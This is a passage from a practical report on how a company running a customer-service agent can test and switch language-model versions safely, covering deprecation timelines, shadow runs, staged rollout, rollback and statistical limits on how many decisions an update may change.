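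Anthropic also retired eight models in those 12 months, according to its *Model deprecations*, and requests to a retired model fail. The company promises at least 60 days' notice, and every notice since December 2025 has given 60 to 62 days. It tentatively plans to keep each of its newest models available for at least a year after launch. A customer therefore has to change models about once a year, but one that adopts every Opus release changes about every two months. Amazon and Google set their own dates for some of the Claude models they host.

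Suppose the travel company's agent runs on Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic gave notice on 23 November 2026, and the model retires on 22 January 2027. The times below are rough estimates for a company of this size.

| Step | Condition for moving on | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the versions of the model, prompt and tools | The log identifies the model behind every response | 1 day |
| Watch for unannounced changes | The model in use still behaves as it did | A few minutes every day |
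| Rerun recorded cases | Every category of risk meets its own limit | 5 days |
| Recalibrate classifiers | False alarms and detection are at the agreed rates | 3 days |
| Run the candidate in shadow | Unexpected changes stay below a limit | 7 days |
| Release to 5 per cent of customers, then 25 per cent | No limit is crossed | 14 days |
| Release to everyone, with the old model ready for rollback | No limit is crossed | 14 days |

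The new model reaches all customers after 30 days, and the rollback period ends after 44. That leaves 16 of the 60 days for repairs and repeated tests if the company starts at once. The company has to start by 9 December to finish before the retirement date.

A company that put all 12 releases through the first 30 days, one after another, would spend 360 days a year testing. Updating twice a year would take 60 days and still keep the company well ahead of most retirement dates. Skipping releases is therefore reasonable unless a new model fixes a problem the company has.

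### Fixing the version and watching for changes

The company should request a model by its most specific name, such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", and store that name with the prompt, tool descriptions and classifier thresholds used to test the model. The name in the request doesn't always identify the model that answered. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains how software can retry a refused request on another Claude model. The harness should log which model produced each response, or staff could blame Fable 5 for another model's mistake.

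A new model can also reject requests that the old one accepted. The latest version of Anthropic's programming interface no longer accepts the "temperature" setting, which controlled how randomly a model chose its words, and returns an error if a harness sends it. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* add that Fable 5.1 rejects requests that force the model to call a tool. If the travel company relied on that feature to make the agent read a booking before proposing a refund, it would need a gate to check that the agent had read the booking.

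Another change affects controls that edit a conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check on the encrypted records of a model's reasoning, which the harness sends back with each request. The request fails if the harness has changed an earlier message, the system prompt or the list of tools. Anthropic introduced the check to stop others from extracting Claude's reasoning to train rival models, but ordinary controls can also trigger it, for example by deleting a passport number from an old message or withdrawing a tool in the middle of a run. The company running the harness can have the affected reasoning dropped, or use a newer function that changes tools without editing earlier turns.

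The check applies to every account on Fable 5.2, but only to accounts created since 31 August 2026 on Opus 5.5. A new test account could produce errors that the company's older production account would not, or the reverse, so the tests should use an account subject to the same rules as the production one.

Fixing the model version in place cannot prevent faults on the provider's side. *Test Before You Deploy* cites Anthropic's report on three faults in August 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests while the interface stayed the same. In *AI Assurance*, Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) argue that only continuous testing can reliably catch silent deterioration. Their employer, the consultancy Thoughtworks, has an interest in selling such work, but a release-day test cannot catch a fault that starts a month later.

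The travel company could send the same 300 stored requests to its model every day, in a test copy of the system, and compare the proposed actions with the original ones. Suppose 2 per cent normally differ by chance, or about six a day. An alarm set at 15 differences would then go off by chance about once every two years. If a real change raised the share to 8 per cent, the alarm would have about a 98 per cent chance of going off on the first day. Staff should then repeat the test and, if the result holds, treat the model as a new one.

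### Rerunning recorded cases

*Test Before You Deploy*, an April 2026 paper from the Norwegian university NTNU, proposes a structure for this step. The company writes "production contracts", which are requirements with measurable limits. It groups its tests by risk and blocks the update if any group misses its limit, regardless of the overall average. In the paper's example, a programming assistant must pass more than 95 per cent of its database tests, produce valid formatting every time and commit no security violations.

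In the small manual trial from the previous section, the researchers ran 25 prompts three to five times each on seven Claude models. Code for logins and databases stayed mostly stable across models, while code for tasks that required structured data varied more, a pattern that a single average could have hidden. Given a prompt with missing data, for example, Haiku 3.5 produced the requested data structure, but three larger models returned an empty one because of security concerns.

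The trial shows that the method can find problems, but not how many it would miss. The researchers chose the prompts and limits by intuition, and the web interface they used did not identify exact model versions. Five runs are also too few to test a requirement that must always hold, because a model that complies 80 per cent of the time has a 33 per cent chance of passing all five.

The company also has to decide whether to replay old runs or start new ones. In a replay, the new model receives the records that the old model looked up. This takes less computation, but it hides any difference in what the new model would have looked up itself. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes*, using programs that choose which part of a screenshot a model examines before it clicks. Replay needed one request per task, compared with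 two to four for a new run. It was least accurate mainly where the old model's close-up views had all missed the target. The experiment could not show whether replay would detect the most important failure, a program going from helpful to harmful after a model change, because none of the programs clearly did so.

The travel company can replay simple booking questions. For refunds, cancellations and anything involving passports, it should start new runs against simulated tools, because a new model that reads a passport record unnecessarily would trigger the rule on later emails. Once these cases pass, staff reset the classifier thresholds using the new model's answers, as described in the previous section.

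### Shadow run, limited release and rollback

In a shadow run, the candidate model works on live requests and can read real bookings, but nothing it proposes takes effect. When it proposes a refund, cancellation or email, the harness records the proposal, runs it through the gates and returns a simulated confirmation. Running it on a tenth of the traffic for a week covers 350,000 requests. At the old rate of one violation in 10,000, about 35 would be violations, so a doubling to 70 would be easy to notice before any customer is affected.

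However, customers reply to the old model's messages, not the candidate's, so the two conversations soon stop being comparable. The harness should therefore give the candidate the real conversation up to each point and compare only its next action with the old model's. This method can miss behaviour that develops over several turns, such as offering a refund after a customer's third complaint.

The limited release can reveal that behaviour. The company should assign customers rather than individual requests to the new model, so that nobody switches models halfway through a case. It should also set the limits that trigger a rollback before the release, while nobody is under pressure to defend the new model. One payment without a required approval could be enough to trigger one. For less serious signs, the limit could be a doubling of false blocks or a 50 per cent rise in the refunds that supervisors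 reject. Once a limit is reached, the control plane sends all new runs to the old model.

### Runs already under way

Switching models mid-run can cause mistakes without any error message. *Updating AI Agents safely in production* (van Dongen and Guardiani, 2026) gives the example of an agent that checks payments for fraud. A tool returns a risk score of 8 on a scale of 0 to 10. Before the model reads the score, engineers install a new version of the tool that uses a scale of 0 to 100. The model receives the old score with the new tool description, takes 8 out of 100 to be nearly harmless and lets the payment through.

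Their solution is to finish every run on the version it started with, including the model, prompt and tool descriptions, and to start new runs on the new version. Operators can still move or restart a run, but only deliberately. The article promotes software from their company, Restate, but the travel company could apply the same rule in its own harness.

Van Dongen and Guardiani also propose freezing the guardrails with the run, which needs changing. A refund that waited a week for an airline's answer would still have the 500-euro approval threshold even if the company had since lowered it to 300. The company should freeze whatever the model needs to interpret its earlier steps, but the payment service should apply the current refund rule to every run.

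A rollback raises the same problem in reverse. Older models cannot read Fable 5.1's reasoning records, and Anthropic's interface drops those records. A run moved back would keep its messages and tool results but lose the reasoning behind them. It is safer to let such runs finish on the new model with a supervisor approving each consequential action, or to hand them to staff.

No run can continue on a model after the model retires. Most of the travel company's runs take minutes, but a few may wait weeks for an approval. A week before the retirement date, the company should end any runs still using the old model and start new ones from the booking and payment records. Before starting each new run, it has to query the payment service so that the run does not repeat a refund.

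### Declaring where behaviour may change

A shadow run produces a count of changed decisions, but a useful update is supposed to change some. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, published in November, propose counting only the changes outside an area declared in advance. Before training an update, the developer describes the inputs on which decisions may change, and publishes a fingerprint of that description so that nobody can redraw the boundary later. They call this area a "declared change envelope", E. After training, both models process the same inputs, and the measure is:

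leakage = the share of inputs outside E on which the old and new models make different decisions

The developer can measure leakage without knowing the correct answers, because the measure only compares two models. Improvements outside the envelope E therefore count as leakage too. The developer also has to report how much of the traffic E covers, since an envelope that covered everything would have no leakage and a customer would learn nothing from it.

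Usama and Qadir trained narrow updates on open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and tested them mainly on multiple-choice questions from 11 subject areas. When they used LoRA, a cheap method that trains a small addition to the model, updates for a subject or a policy kept only about 7 to 36 per cent of the changed decisions inside the declared area. These are the results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B:

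| Purpose of the update | Share of questions in the declared area | Share of all changes inside it | Leakage | Leakage with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve medical answers | 18.4% | 33.5% | 9.9% | 3.3% |
| Improve legal answers | 11.1% | 24.0% | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| File science news under business | 8.9% | 9.7% | 21.8% | 1.6% |

Accuracy scores would not have revealed the problem with the medical update, because accuracy outside medicine rose by 1.1 percentage points even though 7.7 per cent of the answers there switched between right and wrong. The news update was worse because "business" was always option C in the training examples, and the model partly learned to prefer C. Shuffling the options reduced the news update's leakage to 7.9 per cent, still far too much for a change to one filing rule.

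Anchoring was the remedy that worked. During training, the developer also runs unlabelled prompts through the old model and penalises the new one for assigning different probabilities to the answers. The prompts have to use the same format as the real traffic, and ordinary chat text barely helped. Training more gently, or penalising changes only on the training examples, either left too much leakage or lost much of the intended change. With anchoring, the news update kept its full effect, but the medical update on Qwen lost part of an already small gain, and updates to another model, Mistral-7B, still leaked too much in most tests.

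The method failed on open-ended chat. Usama and Qadir had unchanged models answer 2,000 prompts again, changing only how many requests the computer processed together. The substance changed in 21.4 per cent of Qwen's answers and 11.4 per cent of those from the other main model, Llama, because tiny numerical differences grow over a long answer. The old model's own answers varied too much for any update to meet a limit of 5 or even 10 per cent.

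An average can also hide a large change in one group of answers. One anchored update, meant to alter individual facts, had an overall leakage of 5.3 per cent on Qwen but changed about 90 per cent of the answers to closely related questions. The travel company should therefore set separate limits for refunds, cancellations and passport requests.

### How many cases a limit requires

Suppose the company wants 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent of decisions outside the declared area have changed. If the true share were 5 per cent, the chance of seeing no change in n randomly chosen cases would be 0.95 to the power of n. This is 5.1 per cent for 58 cases and 4.8 per cent for 59, so a single test of 59 cases without a change is enough.

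That number is valid only if the company chooses it in advance and checks the result once. Checking repeatedly and stopping when the result is favourable will pass too many bad updates. In a simulation by Usama and Qadir with a 2 per cent leakage limit, rechecking an ordinary bound every five cases passed 33 per cent of updates with leakage exactly at the limit, instead of the intended 5 per cent.

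Their own bound allows a check after every case. If no decision has changed, an update passes once:

(n + 1) × 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The left side is 0.0503 for 157 cases and 0.0481 for 158, so the company needs 158. The factor n + 1 raises the number of cases needed so that the company can check the results at any time. If one decision changes, the requirement rises to 93 cases for a fixed test designed to allow one change, and to 210 under continuous monitoring. Real updates usually change more than one decision, and six anchored updates in the paper needed between 200 and 1,750 cases to meet the 5 per cent limit.

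A limit of five per cent is also loose, since it would permit up to 25,000 changed decisions a day at the travel company. A limit of 0.1 per cent would require a fixed test of 2,995 cases with no changed decisions, which the model's ordinary variation would probably make impossible. Even on multiple-choice questions, unchanged models gave different answers when rerun in 0.4 to 1.2 per cent of cases. The company should first compare the old model with itself to measure this variation. It should rely on the limit in the payment service to enforce the maximum refund.

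### What a customer without the weights can use

A company that rents its model can't change the weights, which are the model's numerical parameters, so it can't use anchoring. It can still declare an area, compare the two models' decisions and apply the sample sizes, because these steps need only the models' outputs. It must collect the old model's decisions before the provider retires that model. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model can use the whole method.

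The travel company's declaration would be an expectation rather than a promise, because the provider did not train the new release to stay within it. A full release will probably exceed the 5 per cent limit, since even fine-tuning changed 6 to 14 per cent of decisions in ten publicly available versions of the paper's main models. The comparison is still useful for choosing which cases staff read.

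The company can partly avoid the problem with open-ended chat by comparing the type of outcome and the amount instead of the wording, as in the previous section. Usama and Qadir suggest summarising responses as decisions in this way, but they did not test agents that use tools.

### Changes declared in advance to regulators

Two sets of rules, as Usama and Qadir describe them, already give special treatment to changes declared in advance. Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must pass an initial conformity assessment, and changes that result from the system's learning need no new assessment if the provider specified them in the initial one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices specify future modifications in a "predetermined change control plan".

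Both arrangements depend on evidence that an update changed only what the maker declared, and Usama and Qadir know of no earlier method that provides this evidence for language models. Their results suggest that an update's stated purpose is poor evidence, since the medical update to Qwen altered about a tenth of non-medical decisions. For a high-risk system, the EU exemption may not cover a switch to a different rented model, because the system didn't learn that change.

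### When the old model disappears before the tests finish

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both released three days earlier. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers without notice. Its other models stayed available.

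Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government withdrew the restrictions about three weeks later and had also asked OpenAI to limit its latest model to vetted partners. A second provider is therefore useful, but it might face restrictions at the same time.

Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the added classifier described earlier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. The model kept its name, but a company that used it for programming would have had to rerun its tests.

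If the travel company lost its model in this way, its best replacement would be a model that had already passed its tests. It should keep the previous model's configuration ready and send the 300 daily requests to that model as well. A customer that had moved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 in those three days could have switched straight back to Opus 4.8.

If the company has no tested alternative, it can admit an untested model with fewer powers. The agent may read bookings and draft replies, while staff approve every cancellation, refund and email. The limits in the payment service still apply. If the agent proposes 3,000 refunds a day and each takes two minutes to approve, supervisors would need 100 hours a day, so the company may have to postpone the less urgent refunds.

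Even then, engineers can run a few tests in the first hour. They can repeat their forbidden refund attempts by every route, since those tests don't need a model. They can also give the new model 59 recorded refund requests and check that each resulting call has a usable booking number and amount. If all 59 do, the company can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of such calls are malformed. That is good enough if a supervisor reads the agent's refunds, but not if the agent pays them unsupervised.

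Staff should take over any runs that were under way when the model disappeared, first checking the payment service for actions the agent had already completed. If the untested model can't pass even the short tests, the company should switch the agent off and use its standard messages. If the model passes, the company should complete the remaining steps in the usual order and restore the agent's powers one at a time, with refunds last.
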